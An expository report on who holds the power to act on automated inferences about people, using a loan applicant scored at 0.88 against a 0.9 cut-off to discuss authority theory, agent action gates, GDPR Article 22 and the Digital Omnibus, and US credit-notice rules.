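# Inference authority and consequence authority in automated decision systems

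## From output to binding decision: the steps and the terms

Automated decision systems are computer systems that organisations use to estimate something about a person and, in some cases, to act on the estimate. Banks use them to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, welfare agencies to flag claims that may be fraudulent, and employers to rank candidates for a post. The person's situation changes only when the organisation acts on the estimate, for example by refusing an application, imposing a debt or dismissing an employee. A good deal of law and a newer engineering literature concern the steps between estimating and acting, and who may take them.

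Here, an *inference* is whatever a system concludes about a person, whether a score, class, flag, ranking or prediction. A *consequence* is a change in that person's legal position or material situation. *Inference authority* is the standing to produce an inference that others may use or rely on, and *consequence authority* is the power to make a consequence take effect for someone. On the ordinary view, a credit bureau has only inference authority, because it sells scores to lenders but does not reject applicants itself. These terms are descriptive and do not appear in statutes. Legislators and courts draw roughly the same line in other words. They use "decision support" for a tool that only informs, "solely automated" for a decision in which no human takes a meaningful part, and "determining role" for an output on which the later decision depends so heavily that a court treats the output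 as the decision.

### The chain

Six steps lead from a person's data to a result the person can contest. A lender collects an applicant's income, debts and payment history (data). A model converts them into an estimate, such as a 0.88 probability of repayment (inference). A cut-off turns the estimate into an instruction to accept, refuse or refer (threshold). An officer, or software to which the lender has delegated the job, adopts the instruction as the lender's answer (decision). The lender then puts the answer into effect, which for a refusal means recording it, sending the letter and not lending the money (execution). Finally, the applicant may ask the lender, a regulator or a court to undo the refusal (remedy).

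In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) write the middle of this chain as "prediction ≠ recommendation ≠ decision ≠ execution". They also sort what software may do into four sets of rights, covering data access, inference, tools and actions, and point out that access control, the traditional instrument of data governance, governs only the first. A bank can therefore have rules for which employees may read an applicant's file but none for which program may reject the application.

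At a fully automated lender, the threshold, the decision and the execution may be a few lines of code that run in milliseconds. They are still worth distinguishing because each can go wrong on its own. Even if the model is sound, the income figure may be out of date or the cut-off too strict. Remedy has its own weakness, because an applicant who wins her appeal in March still went without the money in January. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) states the general point that reversing a change later does not erase the fact that it occurred.

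### Where the cut-off comes from

If a lender gains 100 when a borrower repays and loses 900 when a borrower defaults, a loan with repayment probability *p* has an expected value of 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* exceeds 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9. For any gain *G* and loss *L*, the cut-off is *L*/(*G* + *L*). A loan to an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.88 has an expected value of 88 − 108 = −20, so a lender that cares only about its own money refuses her.

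The model produced the applicant's score of 0.88, but the cut-off of 0.9 came from the lender's interest margin and how much it recovers after a default. If the margin doubles, so that a repaid loan gains 200, the cut-off falls to 900/1100, about 0.82, and the same applicant gets her loan. The lender must also choose whether to count other people's losses and how much weight to give them, and a better model would not help it choose. If it counts a harm of 50 to a creditworthy applicant it wrongly turns away, the cut-off becomes 900/1050, about 0.86, and she passes. If it instead counts a harm of 300 to a borrower who defaults, the cut-off rises to 1200/1300, about 0.92, and she fails. If it counts both harms, the cut-off is 1200/1350, about 0.889, and she fails by less than a hundredth.

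A more accurate model would not solve the problem either. If the score is perfectly calibrated, exactly eighty-eight of every hundred applicants at 0.88 repay. Lending to all hundred earns 8,800 from those who repay and loses 10,800 on those who default. The lender does better financially by refusing them all, but this turns away eighty-eight people who would have repaid.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) makes the corresponding point about courts that use predictions of reoffending. Someone has to weigh detaining people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who go on to commit crimes. Reasonable people will weigh these differently, because the answer depends on contested judgements about how imprisonment affects employment, mental health and family ties, and about how each kind of error harms the community.

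*Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes "occupancy" (who executes a decision) from "revision authority" (who may change how the decision comes out). The paper is about systems software such as caches and schedulers, where an admission threshold is a policy setting that determines every later run-time choice, but the distinction carries over easily to credit. A program that compares applicants' scores with a threshold of 0.9 has occupancy of the decision. The credit committee that can move the threshold has revision authority, and if it lowers the figure to 0.87, it changes the result for everyone who scores between the two. The human decision that led to a particular applicant's refusal may well have been made at a committee meeting months before she applied.

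### One applicant, four arrangements

If the cut-off is 0.9 again and the applicant's score is still 0.88, the lender can connect that score to the decision on her loan in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Who holds consequence authority | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | Whoever set the cut-off and wired it to the loan system | The refusal stands |
| Referral to an officer | The officer | The application stays open |
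| Refusal stayed pending review | The reviewer, once the review ends | The refusal stays on hold |
| Advice only | The officer | The application stays open |

Automatic refusal is the cheapest option for the lender, and people make every choice in it before the applicant applies. Referral takes an officer's time but can pay for itself. Suppose that checking recent payslips splits the hundred applicants at 0.88 into sixty who repay with probability 0.95 and forty who repay with probability 0.775. The lender refuses only the forty and earns an expected 50 on each of the sixty, or 3,000 in all, so the check is worth making if it costs less than 30 per applicant. The gain depends entirely on the officer learning something the model lacked and acting on it. If the officer simply follows the system's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, the lender makes the same refusals later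 and at greater expense.

A stay is a rule that delays a consequence until review has finished. It gives limited help to someone refused a new loan, since she still has no money during the review, but it can keep the refusal out of her record and hold the quoted terms open. A stay matters far more to a person who already has the thing at issue, such as a credit line, a weekly benefit or a job, because that person keeps it during the review and the burden of delay falls on the institution.

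Under the last arrangement, the officer sees the score of 0.88 with no instruction and formally decides every case. (Under referral, the officer sees only the files that scored below 0.9 and knows why each one arrived.) If the officer refuses everyone who scores below 0.9, applicants fare the same as under automatic refusal. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA that in such a case the score can count as the decision.

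### Belief and action, finding and sentence

Philosophers drew a similar distinction long before lending was automated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a theoretical authority as someone whose judgement gives others a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, and a practical authority as someone whose directives give others reasons to act. A well-tested credit score has something like theoretical authority for the loan officer, because it is a reason to believe that repayment is 88 per cent likely. The bank's instruction to refuse applicants below 0.9 is a practical directive.

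The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how such directives work. In his view they are pre-emptive, which means the officer should let the instruction replace some considerations rather than weigh it alongside them. How many it replaces depends on the scope of the authority. A manager's instruction may settle the question of profit for the officer without settling whether a refusal would be unlawful.

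In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the "normal justification thesis", is that a person has good reason to accept an authority when they are more likely to do what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working it out for themselves. This provides a serious argument against separating inference authority from consequence authority. If the model predicts default better than the officer does, the officer would do better by obeying it.

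In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr first applies the thesis to algorithmic tools as it stands, then raises difficulties. Developers may have coded the wrong rules, trained the system on biased data or set it to optimise the wrong thing. Cyr adds that for some decisions, getting the right answer matters less than reaching it ourselves or having a responsible moral agent reach it. The lending case suggests a simpler difficulty. Under the thesis, authority over someone depends on that person's own reasons. A lender's system may help the officer do what the lender wants, but it doesn't help the applicant act on her reasons, so at most it has authority over the officer.

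Philosophers disagree about how much authority over belief differs from authority over action. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) offers a reading of Raz on which the two share one basic structure and differ only in added elements. Heidi Hurd and others have argued that the state's authority is only theoretical, meaning that it can at most be a good guide to duties people already have. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas start from a thinner definition of practical authority, as authority in relation to action rather than belief. That definition is enough for the credit example. Whatever the two kinds of authority have in common, a reason to believe that an applicant has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting is not a reason to refuse her until somebody brings in the 100 and the 900.

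Consequence authority is also wider than practical authority as philosophers use the term. A benefits agency that raises a debt against a claimant imposes a duty. This is an exercise of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a normative power, the ability to alter people's rights and duties by following a set procedure. A bank that declines to lend imposes no duty, but it leaves the applicant without the money, which may hurt her just as much.

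In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. A *verdictive* delivers a finding based on evidence or reasons, and his examples include grading, ranking, rating, assessing and diagnosing. An *exercitive* exercises a power, as when someone dismisses, fines, grants, levies or annuls. Austin distinguished judging that something is the case from deciding that it shall be, and compared this to the difference between a verdict and a sentence, or between assessing damages and awarding them. In these terms, a credit score is a verdictive and a refusal of credit is an exercitive.

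Austin saw that the classes overlap, and two of the overlaps matter for automated systems. First, an official finding can change a person's status. An umpire's call makes the batsman out, and a jury's finding makes the defendant a convicted felon, even though both are still supposed to be correct on the evidence. So where a rule attaches a penalty to the status "high risk", an official who assigns that status has already changed the person's position, and calling the output a mere finding is misleading. Second, Austin put *advise*, *recommend* and *warn* among the exercitives. On his classification, a screen that shows "0.88" presents a finding, while one that shows "recommend refusal" advocates a course of action, though vendors tend to describe both as decision support.

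### Being right and being entitled

Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine being much better than a friend at managing the friend's money, with a fine investment record and genuine concern for the friend's welfare. None of this entitles the reader to take over the accounts. They distinguish who exercises power, how, and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency all concern how power is exercised. Legitimacy, in their usage, concerns who exercises it, and doing well on the other two questions does not settle that.

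The philosopher Lazar makes the same distinction in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, but uses the terms differently. He calls power legitimate when people use it in the right way, and says it has proper authority when the right people use it. His example of legitimacy without authority is Facebook's Oversight Board, the panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions. He suggests that people exercise power with automated systems, which perhaps do not exercise it themselves. His fuller paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), adds that justifying a decision itself does not settle whether the procedure was right or who was entitled to make the decision.

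Some theorists reject the division, holding that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better. On that view, a good enough system would earn consequence authority by its results. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that even then there is still a complaint, like that of a friend whose money someone else has managed well. This seems right for the friend but less clearly right for a bank, whose power to refuse loans the law already recognises. They concede that many lenders and employers may need no new authorisation. They are concerned with new holders of power. When American courts began to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in deciding on pretrial detention, its maker Northpointe gained an influence over liberty that had belonged to the state. A vendor that sets a lender's cut-off is in a similar position, though the stakes are lower.

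### Three kinds of separation

Institutions separate inference from consequence by legal, organisational and technical means. Legal separation determines who may decide. For example, a statute, contract or internal rule may allow only a credit officer to refuse credit. Organisational separation assigns production, approval and review to different people. This is a long-standing practice in accounting, where the person who initiates a payment may not also approve it. Technical separation concerns whether the system has the permissions needed to carry out the consequence.

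*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses much larger risks, but its discussion of delegation applies to any loan office. A system's technical access may exceed its formal authorisation, and written restrictions work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them. For example, a scoring service with a credential that lets it write to the loan ledger can reject applicants regardless of the credit manual's rules. Reviewers also need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

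Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, set out how to withhold that ability. In their design, the model can only emit a structured proposal that states the exact action, amount and recipient. A separate, rule-bound component checks the proposal against the current mandate, policy version, limits and approvals. It returns either a denial or a single-use token tied to that proposal, with a reason code in both cases. The system that carries out transactions accepts nothing without a valid, unexpired and unused token. For lending, the model gathers evidence and proposes terms, the control component checks product eligibility and whether the lender has approved this version of the model, among other things, and adverse decisions go to human review "where applicable". Gong and colleagues note that the reason code explains why the control component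 allowed or blocked an action, which may fall short of the explanation an applicant is legally entitled to, and that a technical record can make a grant of authority enforceable without making it legitimate.

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents in general, limits the gate to three outcomes. *Permit* lets the action run, *deny* blocks it, and *defer* suspends it until further input arrives, such as a human's approval. *Defer* is the technical counterpart of referral and the stay.

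Engineers built these gates mainly to stop software from doing things, which is a problem when the harm comes from something not happening. Gong and colleagues want their control component to "fail closed", meaning that no transaction goes through when it cannot verify a mandate or an approval. That protects a bank from paying out money by mistake, but it doesn't help the applicant at 0.88, who gets no loan whether the transaction is blocked or her application is refused. A gate that protects her has to require permission for the refusal itself, and one that protects a benefit claimant has to require permission to stop the payment.

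Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, provide the fullest vocabulary for checking such arrangements, which they developed partly on their own firm's protocol. They split authority into nine powers: proposal, authorisation, approval, command, policy decision, policy update, veto, execution and evidence. In the loan office, different parties might hold these powers. The scoring system proposes the refusal, the credit policy authorises refusals below 0.9, an officer approves this one, a committee can update the policy, and whoever keeps the log controls the evidence. "Authority" here means only the power to affect what happens, whether or not anyone is entitled to it.

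The next step is to identify the smallest set of parties that could make the event happen without anyone else's agreement, counting parties under common control as one. Permission does not guarantee that the event happens. If an officer approves a refusal but the ledger rejects the entry, the loan may not be refused. The event can also happen without the required permission. If the lender's procedures require an officer to confirm every refusal, but the vendor that hosts the model can push an update that makes confirmation automatic, the vendor can refuse the applicant alone.

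## The view that a person must take the decision

Some lawyers and legislators think the law should forbid an organisation to refuse, dismiss or penalise anyone unless a person has made the decision. A machine may still produce the inference, but consequence authority must stay with a person. They think the matter is too important to leave to an organisation's own procedures, because a lender that requires an officer to confirm every refusal can drop that requirement when officers become too expensive. The EU comes closest to this position in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

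### The case for a human decision-maker

A credit score predicts that an applicant will do what people who resemble her in the data did. Defenders of human decisions think that anyone about to refuse her should first consider her individual case. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns calls this "individual justice", which means assessing each case on its merits without generalising from others. A system that learns from past cases generalises by design, so Binns sees individual justice as a reason to keep human judgement in the process.

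Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues from agency instead. Whether someone repays a car loan or reoffends on bail depends partly on what that person chooses to do, and Douglas thinks nobody should automate decisions that rest on predicting such choices. But a loan officer who refuses an applicant because he expects her to default has also predicted her choices, so the argument counts against refusing people based on predictions, whoever makes them. If having a human decide is more respectful, it is probably because he can tell the applicant about his doubt and change his mind when he hears her answer.

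Defenders also want someone to be answerable for the result. They mean that some person should have considered the reasons for refusing this applicant and be able to defend them. Legal liability isn't enough, since the bank is liable for its refusals whether or not an officer looked at them. A credit committee can defend a cut-off of 0.9 in general, but if software applies it, nobody has considered whether it was right to apply it to this applicant. An officer with little control over the system does little to meet this demand, and may end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", the position of a human operator who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure.

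The most practical argument is that a person can notice when a fact matters even if nobody built the system to weigh it. Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments because she spent eleven weeks in hospital, but her file shows only the missed payments. The lender could add a field for hospital stays, but the next applicant may have missed payments because her employer's payroll system failed, and no set of fields will cover every case. A loan officer could take either reason into account, though he could also be swayed by facts that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's accent. This argument supports having a person look at unusual cases more than it supports having a person decide every case.

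The American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects the whole approach in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He thinks that many complaints about machine decisions are really about bad machines, and that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This is a serious reply to the argument from unusual facts, because it is unclear whether officers who hear about the hospital make fewer mistakes overall. It is a weaker reply to the demand for an answerable person, which a defender could make even if the machine were more accurate.

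### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number, under a project called SAFARI. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved judging human behaviour on automated processing that profiled the person or described their personality. Administrative bodies and private firms could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis, so a bank could use a profile if it also relied on something else.

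A token reviewer cannot satisfy the rule for courts, because adding a human does not make the profile an acceptable basis for a decision. The rule also excludes profiles that might be informative. When the EU wrote its own rule, it adopted the weaker version, which includes the word "solely".

The European Commission explained its reasons in memoranda to its drafts of 1990 and 1992. In the first, it expressed concern that powerful institutions would decide about people on the basis of their "data shadow" and leave those people no way to influence the outcome. In the second, it warned that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Its example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. This second warning fits the rule badly because it describes a person who defers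 to the machine, whereas the rule restricts decisions in which no person takes part.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It allowed two exceptions. A law could authorise such decisions if it also protected the person's interests. An organisation could also automate a decision on a contract if it granted the person's request or gave her some protection, such as a chance to put her point of view. A lender therefore needed safeguards to refuse a loan automatically, but not to approve one.

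The GDPR, which replaced the directive, dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects, so a simple automated check can now fall within the rule. It also dropped the special treatment of granted requests. It narrowed the contract exception to decisions that are necessary for the contract, but added an exception for explicit consent.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 restricts an outcome only if it meets three conditions: it must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

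The GDPR does not define "decision". A lender's refusal clearly qualifies, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the word broadly enough to cover some credit scores. "Solely" is the most disputed condition. In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, the member states' data protection authorities gave examples of qualifying effects. Legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. Similarly significant effects include refusing credit, a job or a university place. The authorities consider that most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, but that an advertisement exploiting someone's known weakness might.

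If an automated refusal meets all three conditions, it is lawful only under one of the exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- **Authorising law.** EU or national law permits the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed. Consent must be free, so a lender that relies on it usually needs to offer a human decision to people who decline.

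Under the 2018 guidelines, automation counts as "necessary" only if the organisation has no effective and less intrusive way to achieve the same end. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may base such an automated decision on sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case.

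An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide at least a human who will intervene if the person asks, a chance for her to express her point of view, and a way for her to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

The exceptions therefore change the human's role from deciding before anything happens to the applicant, as under the general rule, to reviewing an automated refusal if she asks. The refusal has effect in the meantime, because Article 22 does not suspend it. Someone who thinks that a person must *take* the decision should regard the exceptions as concessions, even when the later review is thorough.

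Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or only lets individuals object to them. Its wording, "the right not to be subject to a decision", allows both readings. If it were only a right to object, a lender could automate every refusal and wait for complaints, and most people would not know they had grounds to complain. The authorities treated the article as a ban in 2018, and the Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

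### When human involvement counts

The obvious objection is that the word "solely" encourages token human review. Suppose a lender's model marks 3,000 applications a month for refusal. If no human is involved, the lender needs an exception, must provide the safeguards, and must tell applicants about the logic of the system. If having one officer confirm each refusal with a click is enough to make the decisions not solely automated, none of these requirements applies, and the applicants get the same result with fewer rights.

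The authorities answered this in the 2018 guidelines. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and someone who routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's risks.

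Later guidance explained what this means for reviewers. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, applying the same article before the UK departed from it, advised that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and be able to go against it. In 2025 the Dutch authority warned that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect what reviewers decide.

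It is easy to check whether an officer has enough time. If she works 150 hours a month, 3,000 refusals leave three minutes for each. That may be long enough to notice an extra zero in an income figure, but not to telephone the applicant and learn about the hospital. Giving each file twenty minutes would take 1,000 hours a month, or about seven officers. A lender that employs one officer has probably not provided the review the guidelines describe, whatever her job description allows.

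Courts can enforce the standard. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but it did not show what those employees knew or were qualified to judge. The court found that the employees' part was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated.

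The reply to the objection is legally sound, because adding a reviewer who has no real power to change the result does not exempt a decision from Article 22. An outsider will find it harder to prove that the reviewer lacks that power. If an officer confirms all 3,000 refusals, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may have made no mistake that she could have detected. A regulator would learn more from the files that contained evidence against refusal, and from what happened to officers who went against the score. Even an officer with time and authority may defer to the machine, as the Commission feared in 1992. Legal definitions can't settle whether reviewers do this, but experiments on reviewers provide relevant evidence.

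### The proposed rewording

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a permission, under which a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it meets the contract, law or consent condition.

"Not unless" and "only if" permit the same decisions. The GDPR already allows these fully automated decisions under its exceptions, although *Datenschutz-Reform*, a February 2026 report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, described the proposal as allowing decisions that the GDPR forbids. The new wording would still have mattered somewhat, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and do not have the same reason to read a list of permitted cases that way.

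The Commission's larger proposed change would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under the 2018 guidelines, a regulator can ask the lender with 3,000 refusals why it doesn't hire seven officers. Under the new wording, it would no longer count against the lender that officers could do the work. The lender would have to show only that the decision itself is necessary. Read this way, the test excludes very little, because every lender must decide whether to lend before it enters into a loan.

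Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights network EDRi, made a similar criticism in an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. She argued that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, a company can justify automation simply by building a business that depends on it. The Commission defended its wording on grounds of legal certainty, and that argument has some merit. A human could make almost any decision with enough money and time, so if automation were necessary only when a human could not decide, the contract exception would almost never apply. A legislator could solve this by specifying how much cost or delay makes human decisions impractical, but the Commission's wording removed the comparison with a human altogether.

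The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026, according to the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation. *Datenschutz-Reform* reported that they sharply criticised the Commission's new definition of personal data, which is separate from its wording on automated decisions. The Board had endorsed the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, and the Commission's wording would overrule the test of necessity in those guidelines.

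The governments were also sceptical. In February the Council's Cypriot presidency circulated a first compromise, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22. The revised text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), was only a partial victory. Recital 38, in its preamble, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, a change that Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also noted. But the recital keeps the Commission's view that, for contracts, the fact that a human could take the decision does not prevent the organisation from automating it. Where several "equally effective automated processing solutions" exist, the organisation should use the less intrusive one, which means comparing automated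 systems only with each other and not with the officer.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for weakening the reforms and complains that much of what remained had moved into recitals and guidance. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but they are not binding as its articles are. Although a recital could not abolish the right in Article 22, it might well lead a court to relax the meaning of "necessary", which the article does not define.

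The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Summaries by the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026) and the technology law association SCL describe the GDPR changes, including those on pseudonymised data and late breach reports, and list none to Article 22. Together with the earlier drafts, this suggests that the Council would leave the article's wording alone. What would happen to the recital is less certain, because a short summary could easily omit it and the Council moved other provisions late in the year. For example, the presidency moved a clause on AI and personal data from the articles to a recital in May, and the next presidency moved it back in September (European Law Blog, *A Tempting Shortcut*).

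The outcome also matters for laws that build on the GDPR. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) cites the Platform Work Directive, which gives people who work through apps separate rights to human review. Weaker GDPR rules on automated decisions would leave those rights in place but could deprive workers of information and evidence they need to use them.

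The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position and is expected to do so in February 2027, according to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser digital rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals, according to noyb's account in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, and Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until a new law takes effect, a lender that wants to refuse applicants automatically must satisfy the 2016 text of Article 22.

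## The view that reasons and a right to challenge are enough: US credit and UK data law

Another approach is to let software make the decision and regulate what happens before and after it. A lender may refuse an applicant without an officer opening her file, provided it has tested its system, tells her why it refused and gives her a way to correct mistakes. US credit law has worked roughly like this since the 1970s, although it lets applicants correct the data rather than the decision. The UK moved in the same direction in February 2026.

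### The case for tested systems

Supporters begin by pointing out that officials decide unevenly. The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese cites a 2011 study of an office of the Social Security Administration, where judges hear claims for disability benefits. Its fifteen most active judges granted claims at rates ranging from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. If the judges at the two extremes heard the same hundred cases, they would disagree about at least eighty. If each case has a right answer, at least eighty of their two hundred decisions, or 40 per cent, would be wrong. Even a poor system that got 30 per cent of cases wrong would make fewer mistakes than these two judges.

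Coglianese thinks American administrative law can accept automation with little change. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify a system by disclosing the system's objective and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the officials did.

The comparison is weaker for lending. Anyone can check a thermometer against another thermometer, but a lender that refuses everyone below 0.9 doesn't learn whether those applicants would have repaid, so it has to extrapolate from the people it accepted. It could test its predictions by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With the earlier figures, a hundred loans to applicants at 0.88 would lose an expected 2,000, which may be a reasonable price for knowing whether the model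 is right.

Aziz Huq finds no support for a general right to a human decision in accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to third parties. He proposes instead a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people would be able to enforce in court. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, takes the lesson to be that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

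Statistical calibration would not be enough. If 80 per cent of applicants repay, a model that scores every applicant 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.9 would refuse them all. Huq must mean something broader, since he expects his right to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination too. The right would also be hard for one person to enforce, because a single refusal is almost no evidence of how well a model performs across thousands of people.

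In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) observe that American proposals for regulating AI mostly concern how organisations govern whole systems in advance. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. An applicant with no complaint about the model's calibration may still have very good grounds to contest how it treated her eleven weeks in hospital.

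Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must improve on them. They argue that comparing humans and machines in this way leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Coglianese partly agrees. He worries that an automated state would lack empathy, and suggests a right to human empathy, under which officials would spend the time automation saves them on paperwork listening to people. This may help someone who wants an official to acknowledge her situation, but it does less for a loan applicant, who wants the listener to be able to approve the loan.

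### How a score can refuse a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the version that covers most lenders. It defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines, "alone or in conjunction with" other information, whether they are creditworthy. The Federal Reserve's parallel version contains the same definition (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Regulation B treats refusing credit on the score alone as an ordinary lending practice, whereas in Europe such a refusal needs an exception.

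Regulation B does distinguish between two kinds of system. The Federal Reserve (2010) gave four conditions for a statistically sound one. The developer must:

- base it on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period;
- build it to assess credit risk for a legitimate business purpose;
- use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it;
- revalidate it periodically.

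Every other system legally counts as "judgmental", including an untested program that refuses people without any human judgement.

This distinction matters only if the lender considers age, as the trade site BankersOnline explains. A statistically sound system may use age as a predictor, as long as it does not count being 62 or over against an applicant. A judgmental system may consider age only where it bears on something relevant to repayment, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. The regulation therefore gives lenders more freedom to use age if their systems are tested, as supporters of tested systems would want, but a lender that leaves age out can use an untested model without breaking this rule.

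### The notice and the dispute

Regulation B regulates the refusal more closely. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it takes adverse action, which includes refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot give only her failure to reach the required score as the reason.

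Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must be the principal ones and must describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

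The source of the reasons depends on how the lender reached its decision. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passed the score but an officer refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score fell into a grey band and an officer refused her after a further look, they must come from both the score and the officer's review. A lender that refers borderline files to an officer therefore gives a different notice from one that refuses them automatically, even when the result is the same.

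The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 adds further duties when the lender used a credit bureau's report. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about her. It must also name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In this report's terms, the lender must tell her that the bureau had only inference authority. Under the CFPB's commentary, the key factors behind the bureau's score do not count as the lender's reasons for refusing her, which may differ.

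She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute anything wrong or incomplete in it. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The lender has no duty to reopen her application afterwards. US law thus lets her challenge the evidence but leaves consequence authority with the lender.

### One refusal, from score to notice

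Suppose the lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The pass mark of 600 corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and every additional 20 points doubles the odds. The applicant who was in hospital has 594 points. Her odds are 9 × 2^(−6/20), or about 7.3 to 1, which is a repayment probability of about 0.88, as before.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
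|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 115 | 140 | 150 |
| Debt relative to income | 120 | 122 | 145 |
| Length of credit history | 105 | 117 | 120 |
| Recent credit applications | 124 | 113 | 112 |
| Time in current job | 130 | 110 | 113 |
| **Total** | **594** | **602** | **640** |

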